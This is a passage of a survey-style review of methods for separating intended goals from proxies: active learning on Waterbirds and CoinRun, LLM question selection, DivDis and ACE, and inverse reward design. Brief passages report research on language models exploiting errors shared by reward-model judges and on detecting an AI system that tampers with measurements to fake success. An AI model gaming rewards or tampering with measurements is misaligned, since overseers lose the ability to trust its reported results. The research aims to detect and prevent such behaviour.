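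An agent may be unable to recognise a distinguishing example because training gave it no reason to notice the feature that matters. Because the coin was always beside the wall in training, noticing the coin gave the agent no extra information. Methods for deciding when to ask cannot easily recover information that the network has discarded, which is a reason to use something other than the agent to detect unfamiliar situations. The later benchmark *YRC-Bench* (2025) provides a common test for agents that learn when to hand control to an expert. It covers several environments with simulated experts, and its baselines include both uncertainty about actions and anomaly detection.

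### Regret and information gain

Regret and expected information gain both pick out examples where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour, but they suit different problems. CoinRun's designers knew they wanted the agent to get the coin, so no level could have had any expected information gain about the intended goal. The network had still learned something else, and a level with the coin in the middle had high regret.

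Regret also requires no list of candidate goals. The adversary in the mazes only compared the reward the mouse got with the reward it could have got, so it didn't need the hypothesis that the mouse was heading for the corner. That avoids the problem of a Bayesian learner whose list omits the right answer. When such a learner firmly believes in the proxy, the example that would correct it has a lower expected information gain, but an agent that firmly pursues the proxy has higher regret on that example. The adversary also keeps returning to a level until the agent's behaviour improves, so it acts on the network itself.

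High regret doesn't always indicate a wrong goal, however. A maze that is too difficult for the mouse also has high regret, so some of the adversary's levels will teach skills. That is useful, but someone would still have to look at what the agent does in high-regret levels to find the ones where it pursues a proxy.

The larger difference is that using regret requires a trustworthy reward for every level the adversary might choose, but no theory of what the agent has learned. Such a reward is easy to define for a maze with cheese. For a task such as giving good advice, designers cannot write the reward down, and people's judgements are least reliable in unusual cases. Designers then have to find out what is wanted before they can calculate how far an agent falls short of it.

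## Image and text classifiers that ask for the informative labels

Labeling a photograph of a bird is much easier than writing a reward for good advice, so researchers working with image and text classifiers can usually assume the right answer is available and study which examples are worth paying someone to label. Tamkin and colleagues ran the clearest direct test of whether ordinary active learning finds examples that separate the intended goal from a proxy when nobody has identified the proxy beforehand.

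### Birds on the wrong background

Their main dataset was Waterbirds, in which classifiers must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds digitally placed on new backgrounds. *ExMap* (2024) lists seabirds such as albatrosses and gulls and waterfowl such as mallards as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. In training, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background, which is water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but isn't what the label describes. In testing, only half the birds appear on their usual background, so a classifier that used only the background would fall from 95% accuracy to 50%.

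Few training images can distinguish a classifier that uses the bird from one that uses the background. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that 73% are landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. If someone labelled 320 images at random, on average about 16 would have a mismatched background, and only three of those would show a waterbird on land.

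Tamkin and colleagues also built Treeperson, a dataset of unedited photographs in which the task is to say whether a person is present. About 90% of the training images with people contain a building, and about 90% of those without people contain a tree. The other two datasets have no planted proxy, but their test data differ from their training data. In iWildCam, the task is to identify the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras in new locations. In the Amazon dataset, the task is to predict how many stars a reviewer gave a product from the text of the review, and the test reviews come from new reviewers.

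The procedure was the same for all four:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained network on a small labelled seed set (40 images for Waterbirds).
2. Run the network on a pool of unlabelled examples and score each one by least confidence, a(x) = −max p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to label y.
3. Get labels for the highest-scoring examples (five at a time for Waterbirds).
4. Add them to the labelled set, retrain the original pretrained network on all of it, and go back to step 2.

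An image whose most probable label is at 55% scores higher than one whose most probable label is at 95%, so the people label it first. This is the simplest form of uncertainty sampling, and it uses no list of candidate goals. For comparison, the researchers also ran the loop with images picked at random.

| Dataset | Labels added to the seed set | Gain in accuracy over random labelling | Saving in labels for the same accuracy |
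|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 320 | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| iWildCam | 1,456 | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | 320 | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon | 90 | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

On Waterbirds, accuracy rose by 25 points on the mismatched images. These images made up half the test set, so they account for roughly the whole gain.

The examples the network selected support the same explanation. Mismatched images made up 5% of the pool but a far larger share of its selections. It favoured both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, whereas a method that simply favoured the rarer class would have chosen more waterbirds on either background. On Treeperson it favoured images with a person and a tree, or with a building and no person. On Amazon it favoured reviews from the rarer product categories, although it was not given the category.

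Tamkin and colleagues then varied the share of Waterbirds training images with matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%. The advantage over random labelling grew as mismatched images became scarcer. At 50%, the background no longer predicts the label, so there is no proxy to rule out, and random labelling already includes many mismatched images.

Uncertainty sampling worked poorly in CoinRun, but it probably succeeded on Waterbirds because the pretrained network gave some weight to both bird and background. A mallard in a forest would then provide evidence for both labels and leave the network unsure. Waterbirds also contains few images that are hard for other reasons, so most of the uncertainty came from conflicts between bird and background.

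### What pretraining contributed

The most important control used networks that started from random weights. They gained nothing from uncertainty sampling, even after the researchers tried a range of training settings. On Waterbirds, one of these networks favoured images with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed. It had learned to recognise the background but not the bird, so it could not detect when the two conflicted.

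The amount of pretraining seemed to matter too. A network pretrained on the smaller of two image collections did not beat random labelling on iWildCam, but two networks pretrained on the larger collection did. Making the network deeper without adding data made no difference.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a network separate, easily readable features for attributes such as bird type and background. To test this, they trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, to sort Waterbirds images into the four combinations of bird and background. It used the internal representations of a pretrained network and an untrained one, before any fine-tuning. The classifier was 40% accurate with the pretrained network's representations and 31% accurate with the untrained network's, compared with 25% for guessing.

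The difference looks small because the averages appear to weight each group by its share of the training data, which gives landbirds on land most of the weight. When the four groups are weighted equally, the scores are 47% and 28%, and for waterbirds on land, the rarest group, they are 63% and 19%. Even so, a classifier that is wrong more than half the time is only moderate evidence that the features are separate, and the experiment did not show that this separation causes the better choices.

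Pretraining is also not enough by itself. In preliminary tests on tumour detection in tissue samples and on land use in satellite images, the pretrained networks did no better than random labelling, or did worse. Both kinds of image are very unlike the photographs used in pretraining. Designers therefore have some reason to expect this method to work where the network already represents both the intended feature and the proxy well, and little reason to rely on it elsewhere.

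### An earlier record of failure

Before 2022, active learning had a poor reputation among people who had tried it outside favourable cases. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared three selection methods with random labelling, using three kinds of text classifier on four datasets. At least one method beat random labelling for 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and training set size. But people collecting data have to commit to a method in advance, and any given method beat random labelling only 60.9% of the time. The gains were often below one point, while the losses could be larger. In one case, choosing questions by disagreement within a committee of networks gave 62.8% accuracy, against 70.9% for random labelling.

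The examples chosen for one classifier also worked poorly for others. When Lowell and colleagues selected data with one type of classifier and trained a different type on them, the second classifier beat one trained on randomly chosen examples in only 37.5% of cases. This is a practical problem because labelled data often remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. It may be worse for examples meant to separate an intended goal from a proxy, because two networks trained on the same data can rely on different proxies.

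These results do not contradict the Waterbirds experiment, because Lowell and colleagues tested their classifiers on a random sample of the same data, whereas exceptions to the proxy made up half the Waterbirds test. A classifier that relies on a proxy can do well on a random sample, so a method that finds the exceptions improves the score only a little.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found a cause of failure in active learning that could also hamper the search for distinguishing examples. They tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. The methods generally did no better than labelling examples chosen at random. On a small dataset of sports questions, LXMERT, a model extensively pretrained on images and text, did worse with active learning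 than with random selection.

To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, that probability started low and stayed low. They inspected 100 such examples from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into recognisable groups of difficult questions. Some required reading ("What is the first word on the black car?"), some required outside knowledge, and some were too vague, such as asking what is on a shelf that holds several objects. The active learning methods selected large numbers of these difficult examples first and moved to easier ones only as the difficult ones ran out.

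Vague questions, like the purple shape halfway between a square and a circle, have no clear answer. A question about the word on a car does have one, but a model that cannot read will learn almost nothing from being told it. BALD, which scores examples by disagreement, selected these questions too. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly such outliers, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. They needed labels for the whole pool to identify the outliers, so their result helps diagnose the problem but does not provide a practical fix.

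*Mind the Tail* (October 2026) suggests that choosing difficult examples can cancel the benefit of including more examples that separate the intended goal from the proxy. It describes a way of choosing a subset of Waterbirds to train on, and measures worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. Ordinary random selection gave 52.3%. Random selection with the share of mismatched images, those where bird and background conflict, raised to 18.8% gave 63.7%. With that same share, choosing the easiest images in each group gave 64.0%, but choosing the hardest gave 52.2%, about the same as ordinary random selection. Uncertainty sampling doesn't distinguish images that are hard because the bird and background conflict from images that are hard because the bird is blurred.

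### Confident mistakes and wasted labels

Uncertainty sampling can also miss the most useful examples. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier whose input is two numbers. The label depends only on whether the first number is positive, but in most training examples the second has the same sign. The classifier learns the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and this line is tilted because the examples lie along a diagonal. The classifier is less certain on average about points whose numbers have opposite signs, because the line runs through the regions where they lie. But some of these points are far from the line on the wrong side, so the classifier is confident and wrong about them, and uncertainty sampling never selects them.

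The toy example and the Waterbirds result are compatible, because selecting uncertain images can yield many more mismatched images than random labelling does and still miss the ones that the network confidently classifies by background.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose scoring groups of images instead of single ones. Photographs often come with a record of the camera or region, and birds in one region may appear on unusual backgrounds more often than birds in another. The method averages the network's uncertainty over the images from each source and requests labels for images from the sources with the highest averages. This can include images that individual scoring would miss because the network is too confident about them. The method improved worst-group accuracy compared with standard methods. However, it depends on the records being related to the proxy, and a source full of blurred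 photographs would presumably also score highly.

Even a well-chosen label may have little effect on the network. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that Tamkin and colleagues' approach underuses the labels it obtains. In a large labelled set, the new examples have little influence on training and the network can memorise them, as with the two blue squares among 1,000 other objects. The original experiment largely avoided both problems because it began with only 40 labels, so by the end the network had selected eight of every nine training examples.

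Chew and Wang keep the new examples separate. In its simplest form, their method minimises

L(θ) = L_old(θ) + L_new(θ − η∇L_old(θ))

where θ stands for the network's weights, L_old and L_new are its average errors on the old and new examples, and η is the size of a training step. The second term takes the weights the network would have after one more step of training on the old examples, and measures the error of those weights on the new ones. Minimising it favours weights from which learning about ordinary birds also improves performance on the mismatched ones, which memorising a few exceptions would not achieve. Accuracy on minority groups rose by up to 29.9 points on Waterbirds and up to 24.0 on CivilComments, a text dataset. These are the best cases, but they suggest that how a network trains on distinguishing examples can matter as much as which ones a method selects.

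All of these methods depend on a pool that already contains distinguishing examples, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Waterbirds has at most a few hundred of them.

### Language models that compose their own questions

A language model depends less on a pool of examples because it can write a new example and ask about it. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues applied this to programming in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025). One problem asks for a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. The person might want every copy gone, or might want to keep one of each. Both readings leave [1, 2, 3] unchanged, so that list cannot separate them. A more informative list is [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], for which the first reading gives [3] and the second gives [4, 3, 5].

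In their method, the model writes a sample of programs that fit the instruction and proposes five test inputs. The method then runs every program on every input and asks the person about the input whose outputs divide the programs most evenly. If each program gives exactly one answer, the most even division has the highest expected information gain. The method discards programs that contradict the person's reply and repeats the process. The researchers used a correct program in place of the person, and tried both true/false questions about a proposed output and open questions asking for the output.

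| Problems and model | True/false questions: unselected | True/false: selected by information gain | Open questions: unselected | Open: selected by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| APPS (harder), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| APPS (harder), GPT-4o mini | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

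The table gives the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues observe that selecting questions helps more capable models less. That is true on HumanEval, but the stronger model gained more on APPS, so the benefit may depend on how much room for improvement a problem leaves. They also acknowledge that examples of correct output can help a model even when the instruction is already clear, so the gains do not come only from resolving ambiguity.

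The assumption that each candidate gives one definite answer suits programs better than people. Without it, choosing the most even split amounts to uncertainty sampling. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and computes the full expected information gain. Its example is a game of guessing a famous person. The answers to "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" are both unpredictable, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.89. But knowing who the person is would settle the first question and hardly help with the second, so the expected information gains are 0.80 and 0.01.

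They tested the method on 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories and six language models. A separate language model that knew the target answered the questions. On average, the method succeeded 37.4 percentage points more often than simply asking the model for a good question. With GPT-4o guessing celebrities, the success rates were 45% for simple prompting, 63% when the model first reasoned about what to ask, 64% when it chose the question with the most uncertain answer, and 86% with the full calculation.

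Much of the improvement came from checking candidates against earlier answers. The method has the language model propose candidates, discards any that conflict with those answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. Without that check, GPT-4o's success rate at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%, because the model kept proposing animals that earlier answers had ruled out. Kobalczyk and colleagues similarly found that treating candidates as equally likely worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which were concentrated on too few candidates.

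The task closest to learning a goal was discovering someone's taste in films by asking five multiple-choice questions. Choudhury and colleagues had a language model play the users described in 200 written profiles and rate the resulting recommendations. The full calculation again did best, but its lead was smaller than in the guessing game. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer did no better than simple prompting.

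Later work has extended the approach to other tasks. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) used the game Battleship, where a program can calculate exactly how a question divides a sample of possible boards. It found that 14.6% of GPT-4o's unaided questions could provide no information, and that choosing questions by expected information gain almost eliminated these. *CA-BED* (2026) plans questions over several turns of a conversation, and *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses questions to find the product a shopper prefers. Training a model to ask informative questions itself has proved harder. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian questioner, but the skill did not carry over to a task left out of training.

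Because these methods learn about one request without changing the model's weights, they avoid the dilution and memorisation that Chew and Wang describe. However, they have mostly been tested with reliable answerers, and Kobalczyk and colleagues note that people may answer wrongly or not know the answer. The methods also depend on the language model to generate the right candidate. If every program it writes keeps one copy of each repeated number, all of them will return the same output for [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], and the method will give a score of zero to the question that would expose the misunderstanding.

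## Building rival explanations first, then asking

A question can only separate explanations that someone has already proposed, and training a classifier in the ordinary way produces just one. Suppose every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that classifies by background gets every label right, but it would confidently label a cow in the desert "camel", so uncertainty sampling would skip that photograph. Uncertainty sampling worked on Waterbirds, where the network probably gave some weight to both bird and background. But when the proxy fits every labelled example, which is called complete correlation, nothing in the labels pushes a network to learn the intended feature.

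*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of cows and camels to introduce DivDis, a method for this harder case. DivDis trains several classifiers that fit the labels in different ways, then uses a few more labels to choose between them.

### How DivDis works

DivDis needs labelled examples from the old situation and unlabelled examples from the new one. For the cows and camels, it works as follows:

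1. Take one network that turns a photograph into features, and attach several output layers, called heads. Each head gives its own answer.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the old photographs.
3. At the same time, train the heads so that their answers on the new photographs are close to statistically independent of each other.
4. Rank the new photographs by how far apart the heads' answers are, and ask a person to label the top few.
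5. Keep the head that gets the most of those labels right.

The third step does this by minimising the mutual information between each pair of heads:

L_MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of new photographs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The sum is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

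It may seem simpler to reward the heads for giving different answers. The trouble is that a head can always give the opposite answer to another while using exactly the same feature. Suppose the new photographs contain cows and camels on grass and sand in equal numbers, and the first head goes by background:

| Second head, on the new photographs | Share on which the heads differ | Mutual information |
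|---|---|---|
| Goes by background | 0% | 1 bit |
| Gives the opposite of the first head's answer | 100% | 1 bit |
| Goes by animal | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 0 |

A reward for differing would favour the second row. A penalty on mutual information is as high for that row as for full agreement, and it favours the animal classifier. But it favours a head that answers "cow" to every new example just as much, so Lee and colleagues add an optional penalty for heads whose overall mix of answers is far from an expected one, such as half cows and half camels.

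BALD searches for examples on which existing candidates disagree, whereas DivDis trains its candidates to disagree. A few labels can be enough to identify a rule but not enough to teach it to a network. DivDis eases this problem because it has already trained a head to follow each rule, so the labels are needed only to choose between the heads.

Few labels are needed for that. Lee and colleagues prove that, with N heads, it is enough to label

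m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen new examples to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. If one of two heads is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, 55 labels give 95% confidence. With 20 heads and the same gap, it takes 84. Labelling the examples where the heads differ most should take far fewer, because random labels include many on which the heads agree.

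### Data with no exceptions

To test the method, Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the labelled part of three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, for instance, the labelled images showed only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The unlabelled images came from the original validation set, which includes the other combinations. DivDis used two heads and 16 labels to choose between them.

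The table gives worst-group accuracy. The rival methods are Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest error, and JTT, which concentrates on examples that a first network got wrong.

| Intended feature / proxy | Ordinary training | Better of the two rivals | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird / background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA faces: open mouth / lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
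| CelebA: attractiveness / smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy make-up / big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI: logical relation of two sentences / words such as "never" | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

Guessing would score 33% on MultiNLI and 50% on the rest. The set-up partly explains the large margins, because the competing methods need some labelled exceptions to focus on and were not given the unlabelled images. On wavy hair, DivDis did worse than ordinary training. The ordinary network's fairly high score there suggests it was already relying mostly on hair, so there was less to gain from a second explanation.

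Two other comparisons are fairer. In the first, Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on the Waterbirds data. Averaging the networks' answers gave a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better network gave 36.0%, a small gain because the two differed so little. An earlier method that makes networks rely on different parts of the input scored 33.4%. In the second comparison, the competing methods also used labels from the new situation. One added them to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. Both did worse with 128 labels than DivDis did with four.

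In one task, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the vehicle was the intended feature. On new combinations, ordinary training and both rival methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. One label was enough to find the better head if it was for an image on which the heads disagreed, whereas labelling random images took about 32. A person could also choose the better head without any labels from the new situation, because heat maps of the image regions each head used showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

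DivDis did less well on the usual version of CelebA, where the labelled data still contain exceptions, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% against 81.1% for JTT. However, JTT got that score only when the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires someone to identify the proxy and mark it on a set of images. When they chose settings by average accuracy, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. On the usual Waterbirds data, the same change took JTT from 86.7% to 62.5% and DivDis from 85.6% to 81.0%. DivDis is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows what the proxy is, although its 55% on CelebA is hardly better than guessing.

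DivDis also produced only a small gain on a proxy that arose naturally. In chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Detection is useful for patients who have not yet been treated, and for them DivDis raised the area under the curve (the chance that the classifier ranks a sick patient above a healthy one) from 0.717 to 0.737.

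### False agreement

Labels can help identify the right head only if the heads disagree. With N heads, the starting entropy is at most log₂ N bits, so with two heads there is at most 1 bit to learn, however many labels people supply. If every head classifies by background, they would all confidently call a cow in the desert a "camel", so the expected information gain from labeling that image is zero.

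Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the same problem for panels of AI judges that score a language model's responses. In their simplest model, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all J judges share and a part u of its own. Then

variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

The shared error does not appear in the second line. A panel of five judges with a large shared error, Var(c) = 1, and small individual errors, Var(u) = 0.1, has a disagreement of 0.08, and its average has an error variance of 1.02. A second panel with no shared error and Var(u) = 1 has ten times the disagreement, 0.8, but its average has an error variance of only 0.2. Treating agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore mean choosing the first panel, whose average is less accurate.

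More data from the same judges would not help. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to each response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error on that response. The scores don't change, so determining which version is true requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Human labels are outside evidence, but DivDis requests them only where the heads disagree, so it misses examples where all the heads make the same error. It would therefore be sensible to use part of the labelling budget on random examples. These are inefficient for choosing between heads, but if every head gets one wrong, the right candidate may be missing.

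Training the same kind of model several times is not enough to prevent shared errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that groups of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Language models could still exploit some errors because every reward model in the group made them.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

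DivDis penalizes mutual information between the heads' predictions on the new data, which only helps if the intended feature and the proxy conflict in roughly the right proportion of that data. In the example above, the animal and background heads were independent because half of the photographs showed an animal on the unusual background. If only 5% did, the mutual information between these two heads would be 0.71 bits, and training would push them away from the pair of rules we want. If every new photograph showed a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the heads would always give opposite answers and the penalty would reach its maximum of 1 bit.

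*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes D-BAT, which was developed at the same time as DivDis and does train models to disagree outright. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with DivDis while varying the share of conflicting images in the unlabelled data. As expected from the arithmetic, DivDis did best when half the images conflicted, and D-BAT when all of them did. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Neither tuning the strength of the disagreement term nor adding heads made up for the loss.

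*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, ACE, that requires less from the designer, who sets only a minimum share of new examples on which the candidate rules conflict. If the minimum is 10% and there are 1,000 new images, ACE finds the 50 on which the first head leans most towards "yes" and the second towards "no", and the 50 on which they lean most strongly the opposite way. It trains the heads to disagree confidently on only those 100, then repeats the selection as the heads change. This process can turn small accidental differences between the heads into distinct rules.

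Averaged over six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods when 10% of images conflicted, but did less well as conflicts became more common. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when at least half the images conflicted and poorly when fewer did. The designer still needs a rough idea of how common conflicts are, although Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate this without labels.

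Other researchers have tried to avoid needing data from the new situation. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of D-BAT that needs no separate unlabelled set. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, uses an image generator to supply the missing combinations of features. This can work only if the generator separates features that always appeared together in its training data.

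### A feature that no head finds

A head must also be able to learn the intended feature. Lee and colleagues tested this with images made of four small pictures, each of which perfectly predicted the label in training. With four heads, the best head for each picture was 99.4% accurate on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on vehicles, where guessing would give 50%. The upper bound for vehicles was 68.7%, so the heads hardly used the available information. If the designers had wanted a vehicle classifier, they could not have used labels to select one from these heads.

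Adding heads sometimes helps. Going from two to four improved the results for all four pictures, but Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain beyond two heads on datasets with one main proxy. The type of network and its pretraining mattered much more. Choosing the second-best network instead of the best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, did not predict which would be best. With the second-best network on completely correlated Waterbirds, more heads did not help DivDis, whose worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

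Benoit and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why variety is not enough. A flexible network can fit the old labels and still label the new examples in any way, so 1,000 new images allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different labellings. They prove that 1,999 classifiers could each differ from every other on at least half of those images without any of them beating a random guess. DivDis finds useful rules because networks learn some rules more readily than others, and it fails when the intended rule is not one that the network learns readily. In one of their experiments with D-BAT, changing only the unlabelled images reversed which of two network types worked better. One fell from 89.2% to 55.4%, and the other rose from 56.7% to 77.0%.

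### CoinRun again

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied an early version of ACE to the game in which Langosco and colleagues had found that agents learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Armstrong and colleagues call the general task concept extrapolation, which means extending an idea learned in one situation to a new one where its usual signs no longer appear together. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each.

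ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin. The researchers showed how a person could choose between the two by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. They trained the agent on the chosen function for another 100,000 steps and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels.

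| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the candidate | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin only because it is in the way. The ordinary agent beat that baseline by 3.6 points, and the agent guided by the person's choice beat it by 16.2. In one level, the guided agent also went back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

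The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that had received the true reward in such levels, so it is unclear how many misses were due to the goal and how many to a lack of skill. The experiment also covered only one game with one well-known proxy, and the algorithm was proprietary at the time. The version that Daniels and colleagues published two years later is for image and text classifiers.

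It is still encouraging that ACE found the coin at all, because Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent probably did not represent the coin in its internal state. ACE worked from the images, where the coin was visible.

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a language-model problem more relevant to AI alignment. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) tests whether a classifier can distinguish real success from cases where an AI system only made the measurements indicate success. The trusted examples contain no tampering, partly because convincing fakes may be too hard to build and partly because the people checking the examples could be fooled. Real and measured success therefore coincide in every trusted example. ACE performed about as well as existing methods without using the measurements from the untrusted examples.

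### Reward models and robots

Rival explanations can also be reward models. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on a reward model and, after each labelled comparison, gave more weight to the heads that had judged it correctly. With no labels, the combined heads chose the better of two responses 84.4% of the time on a standard benchmark. With labels for 40 randomly chosen comparisons, they reached 88.8%. Choosing the 40 comparisons by BALD gave 89.0%, and choosing them by uncertainty gave 89.8%. After a single label, however, both methods were about one percentage point behind random choice.

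So active choice added very little, possibly because the heads differed only through random components built into them and training did not encourage them to disagree. The experiment does not show whether well-chosen comparisons would be more valuable with heads trained as in DivDis. Reweighting also gave no improvement on four datasets where the new data came from different sources, such as other cameras or reviewers. The researchers suspect that their heads could not express the right behaviour.

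When a language model produces the candidates, a designer can ask for variety directly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that lists possible meanings of an ambiguous question before deciding whether to ask the user about them. The model is instructed to list only meanings that imply different answers, and to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy. This rule is reasonable for a single question, but it would be risky for a goal that an AI system will pursue in many situations, because an intended goal and its proxy usually call for the same answer in the case at hand.

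*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to robots that learn what people want from demonstrations. Its method identifies which features of the reward the demonstrations left undetermined, then asks people to compare behaviours that differ in those features. In simulation and with human users, this recovered the true reward faster than standard active learning from comparisons. The tasks involved moving objects on a table and had few relevant features. If the method misidentifies what is undetermined, the error also affects the questions it asks.

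## Asking designers about rewards and experts for demonstrations

In the coin and cheese games, the reward was correct, but it was hard to get a network to pursue it. For most tasks, a person has to write the reward and may leave out something important. The alternative is to infer the reward from the choices or actions of people who know what they want. Whether they use choices or actions, these methods assign a probability to each of a set of candidate rewards, so they can use expected information gain almost exactly as Lindley proposed it. Most of them then pass the inferred reward to a planner, a program that works out the best actions for a given reward, so the separate problem of getting a neural network to adopt the right goal hardly arises in these experiments.

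### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an imaginary designer, Alice, who is programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises the reward may drive straight across.

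Under inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward as a proxy, and as evidence about the reward she intended. That evidence covers only the environment she had in mind, because that is where she made sure the robot behaved well. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed, the probability that Alice writes a particular proxy is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

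Here w* stands for the intended weights and w̃ for the proxy's weights. φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows the proxy in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing proxies.

Suppose the robot can take ten steps over dirt, or six steps of which four cross grass. Every step subtracts 1 from the reward, and Alice's proxy sends the robot over the dirt. There are two possible intended rewards. The first subtracts another 2 for each grass square, so the dirt route is worth −10 and the grass route −14. The second has no grass penalty, so the routes are worth −10 and −6. If β is 0.5 and Alice had one proxy available for each route, she would choose the dirt proxy 88% of the time under the first reward and 12% under the second. A robot that began with even odds would now assign 88% probability to the reward that penalizes grass.

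Now suppose the robot also considers whether each lava square lowers the reward by 100 or has no effect on it. Neither training route crosses lava, so the formula multiplies lava's weight by zero and every number above stays the same. The robot's beliefs about lava do not change if they were initially independent of its beliefs about grass.

The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together. In another test, the robot had two terrain sensors that agreed throughout training. Later, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot remained uncertain which one to rely on.

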